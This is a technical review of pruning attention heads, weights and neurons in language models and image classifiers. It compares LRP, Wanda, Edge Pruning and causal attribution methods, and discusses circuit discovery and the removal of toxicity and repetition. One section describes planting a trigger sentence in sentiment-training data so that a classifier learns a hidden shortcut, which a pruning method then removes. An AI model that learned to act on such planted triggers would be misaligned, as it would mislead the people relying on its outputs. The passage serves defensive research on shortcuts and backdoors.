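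### Removing heads without retraining

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) kept all weights fixed in both models they studied, a larger English-French model with 96 encoder heads and BERT with 144 heads. When they removed the translation model's encoder heads one at a time, only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those raised it. At their significance threshold of 1%, 96 tests should produce about one false positive. The largest loss was 0.53 points, from a score of 36.05.

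To remove heads from the whole model, they ranked them by

I_h = average of |Att_h(x) · ∂L/∂Att_h(x)|

where Att_h(x) is the output of head h on example x and L is the model's error. As they acknowledge, this is the first-order criterion of Molchanov and colleagues applied to heads. They normalized it within each layer and removed 10% of the heads at a time. About 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's could go without noticeable loss, after which performance fell sharply. The BERT figure is for judging whether one sentence follows from another. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the share was up to 60%.

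Ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one gave worse results than ranking them by the estimate I_h. This may be because a head's helpful and harmful effects on different sentences cancel in the measured effect but not in I_h. Michel and colleagues did not compare either ranking with random removal.

The 20% for translation is far below the 38 of 48 heads (79%) that Voita and colleagues removed. Part of the gap arises because those 48 were only the encoder heads. When they put gates on all the heads of their WMT model, they could remove 69 of 144 (48%) with no loss in BLEU. The models and languages differ, but much of the remaining gap is probably due to retraining, which let the other heads adapt.

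Both groups found that encoder-decoder attention, which brings information from the source sentence into the translation, is the hardest kind to prune. When Michel and colleagues reduced the last encoder-decoder layer to its single best head, the score fell by 13.56 BLEU. Translation quality collapsed when they removed more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads, but the model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of its encoder heads, or with only 20% of the heads that connect words within the translation. Encoder-decoder heads are harder to remove because they are the only route from the source sentence to the output, while a shortcut carries information past every other attention layer. A head can therefore be hard to remove because of its position in the network, whether or not anyone can describe what it does.

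### Retraining the discarded parts

Michel and colleagues showed that BERT can work without its low-ranked heads, but not whether those heads contain anything useful. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) investigated this on nine language tasks in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They used the same score for heads and extended it to BERT's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They removed the lowest-ranked heads and blocks for as long as the model kept 90% of its performance. Then they built two other subnetworks of the same size, one from random heads and blocks and one from those that pruning had discarded. They tested all three subnetworks before and after restoring BERT's original pretrained weights and fine-tuning again.

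The table gives accuracy in percent, before and after retraining. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, in QNLI whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive. Always giving the most common answer scores 35% on MNLI and 51% on both QNLI and SST-2.

| Task | Full model | High-ranked parts | Random parts | Low-ranked parts |
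|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84 | 76, then 80 | 64, then 79 | 60, then 80 |
| QNLI | 92 | 83, then 89 | 69, then 84 | 63, then 77 |
| SST-2 | 93 | 84, then 87 | 69, then 89 | 62, then 86 |

The ranking clearly matters before retraining, although Prasanna and colleagues chose and tested the subnetworks on the same data, which favors the high-ranked parts. After retraining, the differences between subnetworks vanish on MNLI and SST-2 and shrink on QNLI.

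Most of the "low-ranked" subnetworks include some parts that survived pruning. The corresponding high-ranked subnetworks contain more than half of the model, so there are not enough discarded parts to build another of equal size. Prasanna and colleagues filled the gap with randomly chosen parts of the high-ranked subnetwork. For example, if the high-ranked subnetwork has 60% of the model, the low-ranked one consists of the other 40% plus 20% from the high-ranked part, so a third of it had survived pruning.

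A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers kept only the parts that had survived in all five runs on a task, usually 10% to 26% of the model's weights, and compared them with equally small sets of the parts least likely to survive. Whether the unlikely survivors could replace the consistent ones after retraining depended heavily on the task. The consistent survivors scored 76% on MNLI and the unlikely ones 77%. On SST-2 the scores were 84% and 83%. But on QNLI they were 83% and 57%, and in rating how similar two sentences are, the correlation with the correct ratings was 0.80 for the consistent survivors and 0.13 for the unlikely ones.

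The discarded parts benefited from BERT's pretraining. In the main experiment, they averaged 67% across the nine tasks after retraining, compared with 52% for a randomly pruned BERT of the same size that started from random weights. A part with a low score may therefore still have learned something, even though the fine-tuned model can do without it.

A head's score also depends on what else is being removed. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads on QNLI, 22% of the heads remained at the 90% limit. When they also pruned feed-forward blocks, 49% remained. Many heads that seemed dispensable in an otherwise complete model were needed once feed-forward blocks were removed too.

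### Do the survivors have readable roles?

Prasanna and colleagues repeated the pruning experiment with five random starting values for the small classifier on top of BERT. Agreement about which heads survived was only 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If heads survived because of the linguistic information they encode, much the same heads should have survived each time. Most heads had similarly low importance scores at each pruning step, so small differences determined which ones were removed.

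They then used an image classifier to sort the heads' attention patterns into types, including diagonal (attention to the previous or next token), vertical (attention to punctuation and special tokens) and irregular (no simple description). They treated the share of irregular patterns as an upper limit on how many heads could track more complex linguistic relations. Across all heads, the correlation between surviving in every run and having an irregular pattern was 0.015, or 0.025 when they accounted for how much information each token contributed.

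This does not necessarily contradict Voita and colleagues, because the two groups classify heads differently. Voita and colleagues treat attending to the next word as an interpretable role, while Prasanna and colleagues count it among the simple patterns. The irregular type also includes both heads that track grammar and heads with no recognizable role. Suppose pruning keeps ten syntactic and ten positional heads, and removes ten heads with no recognizable role and ten that attend to punctuation. Half of each group then has an irregular pattern, so the correlation between irregularity and survival is zero, even though every surviving head has one of the roles that Voita and colleagues describe and no removed head does.

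The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence against interpretable roles. The instability is a more serious problem, because a head's role in the pretrained model can hardly explain why it survived if pruning would have removed it when the classifier had different initial weights.

In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) examined whether the known roles of heads should guide pruning. They found that during fine-tuning, the remaining heads compensated about equally for those removed, and concluded that interpreting heads "does not strongly inform pruning".

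Surviving heads are easier to interpret when the task is narrow. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) pruned a language model for the name-completion task from the GPT-2 experiments described earlier. Most of the heads that survived in the late layers attended either to the correct next name or to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The researchers knew in advance which words mattered, whereas a general task such as sentence classification has no comparable list of patterns to look for.

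### Head importance in current models

Newer language models also contain several sets of heads that can each do the same task. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fitted a gate between 0 and 1 to every head in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike Voita and colleagues, they froze the model's weights, so no head could take on a new role. They fitted the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1 and once towards 0. A head counts as facilitating if its gate stays high despite the push towards 0, and as interfering if it stays low despite the push towards 1. A head is irrelevant to the task if its gate follows the push both times.

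On questions about syntax, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating in a typical run. Over ten runs, 68% to 73% of heads were facilitating at least once, but only 0.7% to 1.5% every time. If each run had picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 94% would have appeared at least once and practically none every time, so the selections overlap more than chance would produce. In mathematics, far more heads, 18% to 38%, were facilitating every time. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. They add that their method finds heads that matter but doesn't show what those heads compute. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) states the same limitation for removing heads.

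BERT's tolerance for missing heads doesn't carry over to every current model and task. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) tested four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. Removing 12% to 15% of the heads halved the models' accuracy, even when the heads were chosen using the better of the rankings compared.

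Some of the heads that can be removed with the least effect also have the attention patterns that are easiest to describe. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, studied heads that put most of their weight on the marker at the beginning of the text. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so when nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its weight can go to the marker, which carries no meaning. In Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, removing any one of these heads hardly affected accuracy on a broad knowledge test.

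Sok and colleagues then used the average weight on the marker as a pruning criterion. At a pruning ratio of 25%, Gemma-3-12B averaged 69.4% on eight multiple-choice tests, down from 71.6% before pruning. With a version of Wanda adapted to remove whole structures, it averaged 57.3%. On Llama-3.1-8B, their criterion also preserved more accuracy than Wanda, but it raised perplexity from 7.7 to 20.6, while Wanda raised it only to 10.8. A pruned model can therefore become worse at predicting text without a matching drop in its multiple-choice scores.

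Vertical patterns had the opposite association in BERT, where the heads that survived every run had more of them than average. A head's attention pattern is therefore a poor guide to whether the head is necessary.

A better test of whether someone understands a head is to replace it with the proposed description. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that predict a head's attention pattern from the text alone. They replaced the real patterns with the predicted ones in GPT-2, TinyLlama and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, starting with the heads that the programs matched best, and left the rest of each head unchanged. Doing this for a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average.

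On question-answering tests, deleting the same heads in the same order gave nearly the same results as replacing them with programs, until about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama were gone. Replacing a quarter of the heads is therefore weaker evidence of understanding them than it seems. Many of the heads that a short program describes best are ones the model doesn't need, at least for these tests. Once replacement reached heads that the tests depended on, the programs did better than deletion, which is evidence that the programs for those heads capture something the model uses.

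Removable heads can still do harm if their attention patterns are wrong. When Hayes and colleagues assigned heads programs from an unrelated category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time they had changed 5% to 10% of the heads, much more than when they deleted heads. A head that normally contributes almost nothing probably starts to copy irrelevant information when its attention moves elsewhere. The programs fitted BERT's heads worst, so the functions of many heads remain undescribed in BERT, the model that Prasanna and colleagues pruned.

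## Pruning language models with general, task-specific and unwanted reference data

The number of heads that can be removed from a language model depends on the task, so scores computed on one kind of text can be wrong for another. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), who had tuned LRP rules for image classifiers a year earlier, applied one LRP procedure to three kinds of reference text. They used general web text to look for weights they could remove to make a model smaller, sentences of a single type to look for the weights required for one task, and toxic or repetitive text to look for weights whose removal would stop the unwanted behavior.

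### Scoring a single weight

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues score a weight by the relevance that LRP passes back through its connection:

score of wᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ × dⱼ, where dⱼ = Rⱼ/zⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of the sending neuron, zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to the receiving neuron, and Rⱼ is the receiving neuron's relevance for the model's output. The score depends on the network beyond neuron j only through the factor dⱼ. They average the scores over the reference texts and rank the weights by the absolute value of their average score.

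They compare LRP mainly with Wanda, which comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Its score is

Wanda score of wᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| × √(sum of aᵢ² over all tokens)

Sun and colleagues included the activations because, in language models with more than about six billion parameters, a few activations are around 100 times larger than the rest, so even a small weight can contribute a lot to a neuron's output. For example, if a neuron has weights of 0.1 and 1 that receive activations of 100 and 2, their contributions are 10 and 2. Pruning by weight size would delete the first weight, even though it contributes more.

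Removing only this weight changes neuron j's sum on each token, and the squared Wanda score equals the sum of the squared changes over all tokens. Sun and colleagues describe their method as Optimal Brain Damage applied to each neuron separately, with the neuron's output in place of the model's error. Wanda therefore needs no backward pass, and its score contains no information about the model's answer.

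How much this omission matters depends on which weights are ranked together. A weight matrix has one row for each receiving neuron. Ranking within rows removes the same share of inputs from every neuron, while global ranking compares all weights in the network. The following table shows two neurons with two inputs each, for a single token. Neuron B receives much larger contributions than neuron A but matters much less for the output.

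| Weight | Wanda score | Factor d | LRP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input of A | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Second input of A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First input of B | 40 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Second input of B | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Removing the lower-scored half of each row deletes the second input of both A and B, whichever score is used. With a global ranking, LRP deletes both inputs of B, the neuron that hardly matters, while Wanda deletes both inputs of A.

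For a single token, the two methods agree within a row because all the weights in a row share the same factor d. Over many tokens they can differ, because LRP gives more influence to tokens for which the receiving neuron matters and because positive and negative scores can cancel in LRP's average. Wanda avoids this cancellation by squaring the activations.

### Compression with general text

Sun and colleagues measured how much the grouping of competing weights matters by removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.68 when intact. With Wanda, perplexity rose to 7.95 when all the weights in a layer competed and to 7.26 when they competed within rows. Pruning by weight size gave 17.29 and 13.41, but it gave 8.86 when the competing weights were those leaving the same sending neuron. Wanda makes the same choices as weight size in that grouping, because all the competing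 weights receive the same activation. Most of the improvement over ordinary pruning by size can therefore come from either the activations or a suitable grouping, which needs no reference data. Ranking within rows did not have the same advantage in image classifiers.

Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues chose to rank weights within rows and removed half of the weights from three Llama models without retraining. They used 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, as reference data and repeated the scoring with three different samples. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) and average accuracy in percent on seven tests of language understanding.

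| Model and measure | Intact | Weight size | Wanda | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, perplexity | 7.98 | 24.42 | 11.52 | 11.85 |
| TinyLlama, accuracy | 48.7 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 44.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, perplexity | 5.48 | 16.13 | 6.94 | 7.14 |
| Llama-2-7B, accuracy | 59.7 | 51.3 | 55.9 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, perplexity | 6.13 | 206.82 | 9.86 | 9.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, accuracy | 63.9 | 38.8 | 57.1 | 55.2 |

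Wanda is ahead in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the perplexity of Llama-3-8B, the difference is within the margin of error.

LRP improves with more reference text. With 8,192 passages, it lowered TinyLlama's perplexity after pruning to 11.35, slightly better than Wanda's 11.52 with 128. At about five seconds per passage, the scoring alone would take more than 11 hours, compared with about two minutes for Wanda. The two methods have not been compared with 8,192 passages each, because the standard Wanda program ran out of memory above 1,024. Wanda gains little from extra text, however. Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B with a single passage and got a perplexity of 7.66, close to the 7.26 with 128. They suggest that the size of an activation is easy to estimate from little data. LRP may need much more partly because its positive and negative scores cancel.

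Wanda's success makes it harder to treat pruning results as evidence for an explanation. Pruning with its score, which explains no output, preserved the models about as well as pruning with a score that does, or better. This makes sense for general text because nearly every neuron matters for some passage. Keeping each neuron's output close to normal is therefore a good way to keep the whole model close to normal, even without knowing what each neuron is for.

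But the comparison is also a weak test of LRP. The factor d makes LRP's score an explanation of the output, and ranking within rows removes most of d's influence. The near tie therefore shows that this kind of compression hardly depends on whether LRP's scores are faithful, so it isn't evidence that they are unfaithful.

### Finding circuits with task sentences

Information about the output should be more useful when the task is narrow, because the pruned model can then do without most neurons. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues tested this on OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. They scored the weights on six sets of 128 such sentences, removed the lowest-scored ones and tracked the model's accuracy on the task. They define the circuit as the weights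 that remain while accuracy is still high.

LRP gave the sparsest circuits, followed by Wanda, with plain gradients and activation size well behind. They ran each method with its best ranking, which was global for LRP and gradients and within rows for Wanda, as the example with neurons A and B would suggest. LRP also did best when they removed whole neurons from the feed-forward blocks. Every method did badly when they removed attention heads, and they conclude that in this model the task needs all the heads working together.

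Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, provide evidence for LRP on the same task without pruning. They replaced the activations of individual components with those from a sentence in which the two names were swapped, and measured the effect on the output. They compared the measured effects with estimates from attribution patching and from their own method, relevance patching, which replaces the gradient used in attribution patching with a coefficient from LRP. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

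In ordinary linear layers, the simplest LRP rule is the same as gradient times activation, so the improvement must come largely from the other parts of the network. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat the attention weights and the scaling factors of the normalization layers as constants in the backward pass. A correlation of 0.956 is good evidence that the scores reflect the effect of changing one component at a time. Finding a circuit requires removing many components together, and the correlation does not show how well the scores predict the effect of that.

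A different weakness of the OPT pruning experiment is that Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues set the removed weights to zero, which gives the rest of the network unusual inputs. According to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, a search for parts that still solve the task may then find a new solution instead of the one the intact model uses. The recommended alternative is to give each removed part its activation from a slightly changed sentence with a different correct answer. The part then still sends a normal signal, but one that favors the wrong answer.

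### Learning which connections to keep

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, use this kind of replacement and learn the circuit directly instead of ranking scores. They put a mask z between 0 and 1 on every connection between two components. The receiving component gets

z × (output on the original sentence) + (1 − z) × (output on the changed sentence)

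They freeze the model's weights and adjust only the masks, so that the output probabilities stay close to the original model's while more and more masks go to zero. At the end, they round every mask to 0 or 1. Because all the masks change together, the value of a connection depends on which others remain.

They compared Edge Pruning with two other methods on GPT-2 small, using a varied set of indirect-object sentences. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those with little effect, while edge attribution patching ranks all connections by a gradient estimate of their effect. With 96.6% of the connections removed, the circuit from Edge Pruning diverged from the full model by 0.25, compared with 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for attribution patching. Picking one of the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69. Attribution patching took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC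 more than five hours. Attribution patching did no better with 100,000 example sentences instead of 200, diverging by 3.78, so a lack of reference data does not explain its poor result.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried Edge Pruning on two small transformers whose correct circuits are known because a program built them from written instructions. It recovered both circuits exactly. The results were less definite for GPT-2, whose correct circuits are unknown. The researchers repeated the search with 12 different random starts for each of three tasks. The circuits for each task were equally sparse and equally close to the full model, but any two typically shared only 50% to 70% of the connections found in either. Several different circuits can therefore reproduce the model's behavior, much as different sets of neurons are interchangeable in image classifiers.

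A circuit with few connections can still have many parts. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning* reports that Edge Pruning's circuit for the indirect-object task kept 57% of the attention heads and every neuron in the feed-forward blocks. The paper's own method, which learns masks for individual neurons as well as for larger parts, removed 76% of the heads, and 74% and 60% of the neurons in the two layers of the feed-forward blocks. Its accuracy was about the same as Edge Pruning's (95.8% against 95.2%), but its output probabilities diverged more from those of the full model (0.47 against 0.17).

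### What ranking by attribution misses

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) speeds up Edge Pruning by combining it with attribution patching. The hybrid method first discards connections with very low attribution scores, then runs Edge Pruning on the rest. On GPT-2 small, at about 94% sparsity, it took 26 minutes, compared with 49 for Edge Pruning alone. The resulting circuits scored the right name above the wrong one by similar margins, 3.42 and 3.48.

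Attribution patching alone took four seconds and gave a margin of 3.13, but its circuit lacked some of the heads that stop the model from repeating the wrong name. These heads influence the heads that write the answer, and their individual attribution scores are low. The hybrid kept the four that Gu and colleagues looked for, because it applies the scores only at a lenient threshold and uses the learned masks to settle close cases.

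The circuit with missing heads still had 90% of the margin that Edge Pruning achieved, so someone who judged it only by its answers might not have noticed that part of the mechanism was gone. Gu and colleagues could notice because earlier researchers had worked out the circuit for this task by hand. Their experiments cover one task in one model, and results for attribution patching vary widely between studies. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning*, the circuit that attribution patching found for the same task preferred the wrong name by 0.18.

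Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, tried to repair the ranking itself. Their components are features, the units of a separately trained substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. For a feature b just below the cutoff, they measure how much it adds when a high-scoring feature c is also present:

synergy of b and c = effect of both − effect of b alone − effect of c alone

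They test each such feature with eight sampled partners and raise its rank if the synergy is positive. On indirect-object sentences in Llama-3.2-1B, this lowered the divergence from the full model from 1.33 to 1.22 with 50 features per sentence, but made no difference with 200. The gain is small compared with the variation between sentences (a standard deviation of about 0.6), but the same pattern appeared in a second model and on a second task.

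Chen and colleagues also compare activation size, a score that, like Wanda's, doesn't depend on the output. It did clearly worse than the others. With 200 features, the divergence was 1.32, compared with 0.87 when ranking by LRP coefficients and 0.85 by gradients. Such a score can be good enough for compressing a model but poor at finding what one task needs. LRP had no advantage over gradients here. With 50 features, its circuits recovered 15% of the full model's preference for the right name, compared with 27% for those from gradients. The large advantage of relevance patching in GPT-2 therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of component.

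### One task, two prompts

A circuit can also depend on how the reference sentences present the task. Bhaskar and colleagues applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million connections, as the model evaluated logical expressions such as "(True and False) or True". One version of the prompt contained an instruction, and the other contained three solved examples.

| Connections kept | Number | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
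|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Circuit found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Connections in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each circuit comes close to the full model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find it, but loses more accuracy on the other kind. The two circuits share 1,700 times more connections than expected by chance. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

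Still, the 653 shared connections are only 35% of those that appear in either circuit. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the prompts, because they report one circuit for each kind of prompt, and in GPT-2 the circuits differed from run to run even with the same reference sentences. Repeating the search on CodeLlama with the same prompt would show how much of the remaining 65% is due to chance.

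### Subtracting scores to remove unwanted behavior

The third use of reference text in the study by Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues is to find parts of OPT-125M that serve an unwanted behavior and little else. They score every component twice and subtract:

difference = score on general text − score on unwanted text

Then they remove the components with the lowest differences. For toxicity, the unwanted text came from 93 prompts to which the model gave responses that an automatic service rated at least 0.9 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1. For repetition, they used 53 prompts to which the model gave responses with at most half of the tokens distinct. The general text was 128 samples from the web.

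Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the first layers of the feed-forward blocks, lowered average toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text. Removing about 7,000 weights, or 0.03% of those in the same layers, made responses less repetitive on average, also with little loss in general performance. Removing just 20 neurons also reduced repetition. For both toxicity and repetition, some responses changed much more than others. Removing many more components made the model worse in general. For a comparable loss in general performance, pruning with LRP reduced both behaviors more than pruning with Wanda or gradients.

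The toxicity result needs a control. The prompt-by-prompt comparison uses the same 93 prompts that were used to compute the scores, and the researchers chose those prompts because the intact model's responses to them were extremely toxic. Almost any disturbance that changes such responses will make them less toxic on average, because they can hardly get more toxic. Removing 100 random neurons and testing on new prompts would show how much of the improvement is due to the scores. Removing the neurons chosen by Wanda or gradients also disturbs the model but has a smaller effect, which suggests that the choice of neurons matters.

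Subtraction also doesn't guarantee that the removed parts are unimportant for general text. Suppose one neuron scores 0.5 on general text and 0.9 on toxic text, and another scores 0.01 and 0.2. The differences are −0.4 and −0.19, so subtraction removes the first neuron before the second, although its score on general text is 50 times as high. Perplexity stayed stable in OPT-125M, so such neurons were apparently not a serious problem among the first 100 removed. They could be a problem for behaviors more closely tied to a model's general abilities. Mishra, for example, could not separate the parts that matter for mathematical reasoning from those that matter in general.

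The result also depends on what the unwanted text has in common. The 53 prompts that trigger repetition include "Love is something that", after which the model repeats a sentence. They also include "Repeat this forever:" and "Copy this:", where repetition is a reasonable response. Scores from this mixture don't separate getting stuck in a loop from following an instruction, so removing weights based on them may weaken both. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method needs reference samples that isolate the behavior without involving general abilities, and they leave open how to construct them.

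### Weakening what clean data do not use

Subtraction is impossible without examples of the unwanted behavior. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) considers a user who obtains a classifier from someone else that has learned a shortcut, such as recognizing horses by a copyright tag that many horse photographs carry. The user has a few hundred photographs, none with a tag. The classifier labels them correctly and the explanations point to the horse, so the user sees no sign that the classifier will label a cat with a copyright tag as a horse.

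Their solution is to keep what the explanations show in use on the clean data and weaken everything else. For each weight in a layer, they look for a new value that minimizes

average of (new score − old score)² + λ × (new weight × dⱼ)²

The score is again aᵢwᵢⱼdⱼ, as in LRP. The first term keeps the explanations on the clean data the same. The second makes the model less sensitive to neuron i in general, whether or not the neuron is active on the clean data, and λ sets the balance between the two. If aᵢ and dⱼ are independent, the solution is to multiply every weight that leaves neuron i by

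cᵢ = (average of aᵢ²) / (average of aᵢ² + λ)

With λ = 1, a neuron whose squared activation averages 9 on the clean data keeps 90% of its influence, and one whose squared activation averages 0.01 keeps 1%. Without any retraining, a neuron that responds only to copyright tags would lose nearly all of its influence, even though the user has never seen a tag.

The factor d drops out of this formula, as it does when LRP ranks weights within a row. This leaves the average squared activation, the same quantity that Wanda uses. Linhardt and colleagues derive their rule from explanations, but the rule they apply contains no information about the output. The user still inspects explanations before pruning to confirm that the data are clean.

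If a single neuron responds to both horses and tags, scaling it down would also harm the valid strategy. A second version of the method therefore uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which a layer's activations vary together on the clean data, then weakens the directions with little variation instead of individual neurons. On handwritten digits, the simple version worked well when the shortcut was a small mark in the corner, but lost accuracy when the shortcut was blur, a change of color or a missing part of the digit. The second version handled all four shortcuts.

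Linhardt and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with known shortcuts, using 700 clean images per class. They allowed accuracy on clean validation images to fall by up to 5%. They then added the misleading feature to every test image, so it no longer indicated the class.

| Task | Shortcut in the training data | Result of the second version when every test image has the feature |
|---|---|---|
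| Handwritten digits | Mark in the corner of 70% of the eights | Almost the same accuracy as on clean images (the original model lost about 30%) |
| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses | Colored patch in 1.5% of the images of one class | Accuracy more than 10 points higher than the original, but the shortcut still had some effect |
| Cartons against crates, packets or envelopes | Watermark and web address on 44% of the cartons | Best of the methods for crates and packets, behind retraining for envelopes |
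| Mountain bikes against tandems | Gray frame around 3% of the mountain bikes | No improvement |

Retraining the skin lesion classifier on the clean images raised its accuracy on them but left it just as vulnerable to the patch. When a feature is absent from the new training data, retraining does nothing to reduce the model's reliance on it. Pruning has the advantage of weakening unused parts directly. It also can't create new shortcuts, because it only reduces the model's sensitivity.

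A variant that preserves the model's outputs instead of its explanations did worse than the main method on several tasks. But the variant changes only the last layer of the network, whereas the main method changes many, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of explanations. The shortcuts for skin lesions and mountain bikes are easiest to detect in layers near the input, so the restriction to the last layer may explain the variant's worse results.

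The method also worked on text. Linhardt and colleagues trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to 25% of the positive training reviews. When they added the sentence to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, no better than guessing. They then applied the second version of their method, using 2,000 reviews without the sentence. Afterwards, accuracy was 90.1% on ordinary reviews and 88.8% when every review contained the sentence. The model had relied mostly on the token "fine" inside "unrefined". When they used the shorter sentence "But that's just my opinion." instead, the model did not learn to rely on it.

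In their last experiment, they targeted no particular shortcut. They trained a network to recognize blond hair in portraits of celebrities and selected 200 clean photographs of each class, all ones for which LRP pointed mainly to the hair. They then compared LRP maps of new photographs before and after applying the method. The original network treated shirt and suit collars as evidence against blond hair, and the new one did this much less. It also recognized more of the blond men and more of the blond people with neckties or goatees, while the overall share it recognized hardly changed.

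The pruned network recognized fewer blond people in blurry photographs and in photographs with hats, where the hair is indistinct or partly covered. The original network had used indirect cues in these cases, and the method weakened its use of those cues as well as of collars. In the 400 clean photographs the hair was visible, so the network relied little on either. A low score on those photographs meant only that a component contributed little for photographs like them. A component that encoded a prejudice against men in suits and one that made a useful guess about hair under a hat would both have scored low, and distinguishing them would have required photographs of such people.

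## Pruning reasoning models by the effect of removing heads

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps, often hundreds or thousands of words, before they give an answer. The steps improve accuracy but require more computation for every answer, so engineers would like to prune these models. Each example in the reference data, such as a solved math problem, contains a question, the written reasoning and the final answer, so researchers must choose whether to score a component by its effect on the reasoning or on the answer alone. In small models, this choice can determine whether the pruned model still solves problems.

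### Causal Attribution Pruning

Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, ablate whole attention heads to decide which single weights to remove. Their method, Causal Attribution Pruning (CAP), sets the output of one head to zero and measures how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token:

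Δ(h) = average of (loss without head h − loss with all heads)

The reference problems come from GSM8K (grade-school math), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Removing a head sometimes makes the loss jump on a few problems, so Sheth and colleagues compute the score on three or five separate subsets and take the median. They then convert it to a factor between 1 and 10:

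factor of h = 1 + 9 × (Δ(h) − smallest Δ) / (largest Δ − smallest Δ)

CAP scores each weight by multiplying its size by its head's factor, then removes the lowest-scoring weights across the whole model. A weight of 0.02 in the most important head scores 0.2, so CAP would remove a weight of 0.15 in the least important head before it. Feed-forward blocks hold most of the weights but have no heads, so CAP gives each block the average factor of the heads in its layer.

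The conversion is sensitive to extreme values. If four heads have Δ values of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1, their factors are 1, 1.09, 1.18 and 10. CAP then protects one head and ranks the weights in the other heads almost entirely by size. Something like this may happen in Llama-3, where a few heads scored far higher than the rest.

Sheth and colleagues compared CAP with Wanda, which scores weights by their size and incoming activations. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

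| Weights removed and method | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, StrategyQA | Llama, ARC | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, StrategyQA | Mistral, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 55.2 |
| 10%, Wanda | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 46.4 | 65.1 | 34.0 |
| 10%, CAP | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 45.7 | 65.3 | 34.2 |
| 20%, Wanda | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 34.9 |
| 20%, CAP | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 | 44.4 | 64.8 | 33.4 |
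| 50%, Wanda | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 49.5 | 44.7 |
| 50%, CAP | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 27.3 | 53.0 | 52.6 |

On Llama, CAP beats Wanda by a wide margin on GSM8K with 10% of the weights removed and on ARC with 20% removed, but it trails Wanda by 6.7 points on GSM8K at 20%. On Mistral, the two methods differ by at most 1.5 points until half of the weights are removed, at which point CAP scores higher on all three tests.

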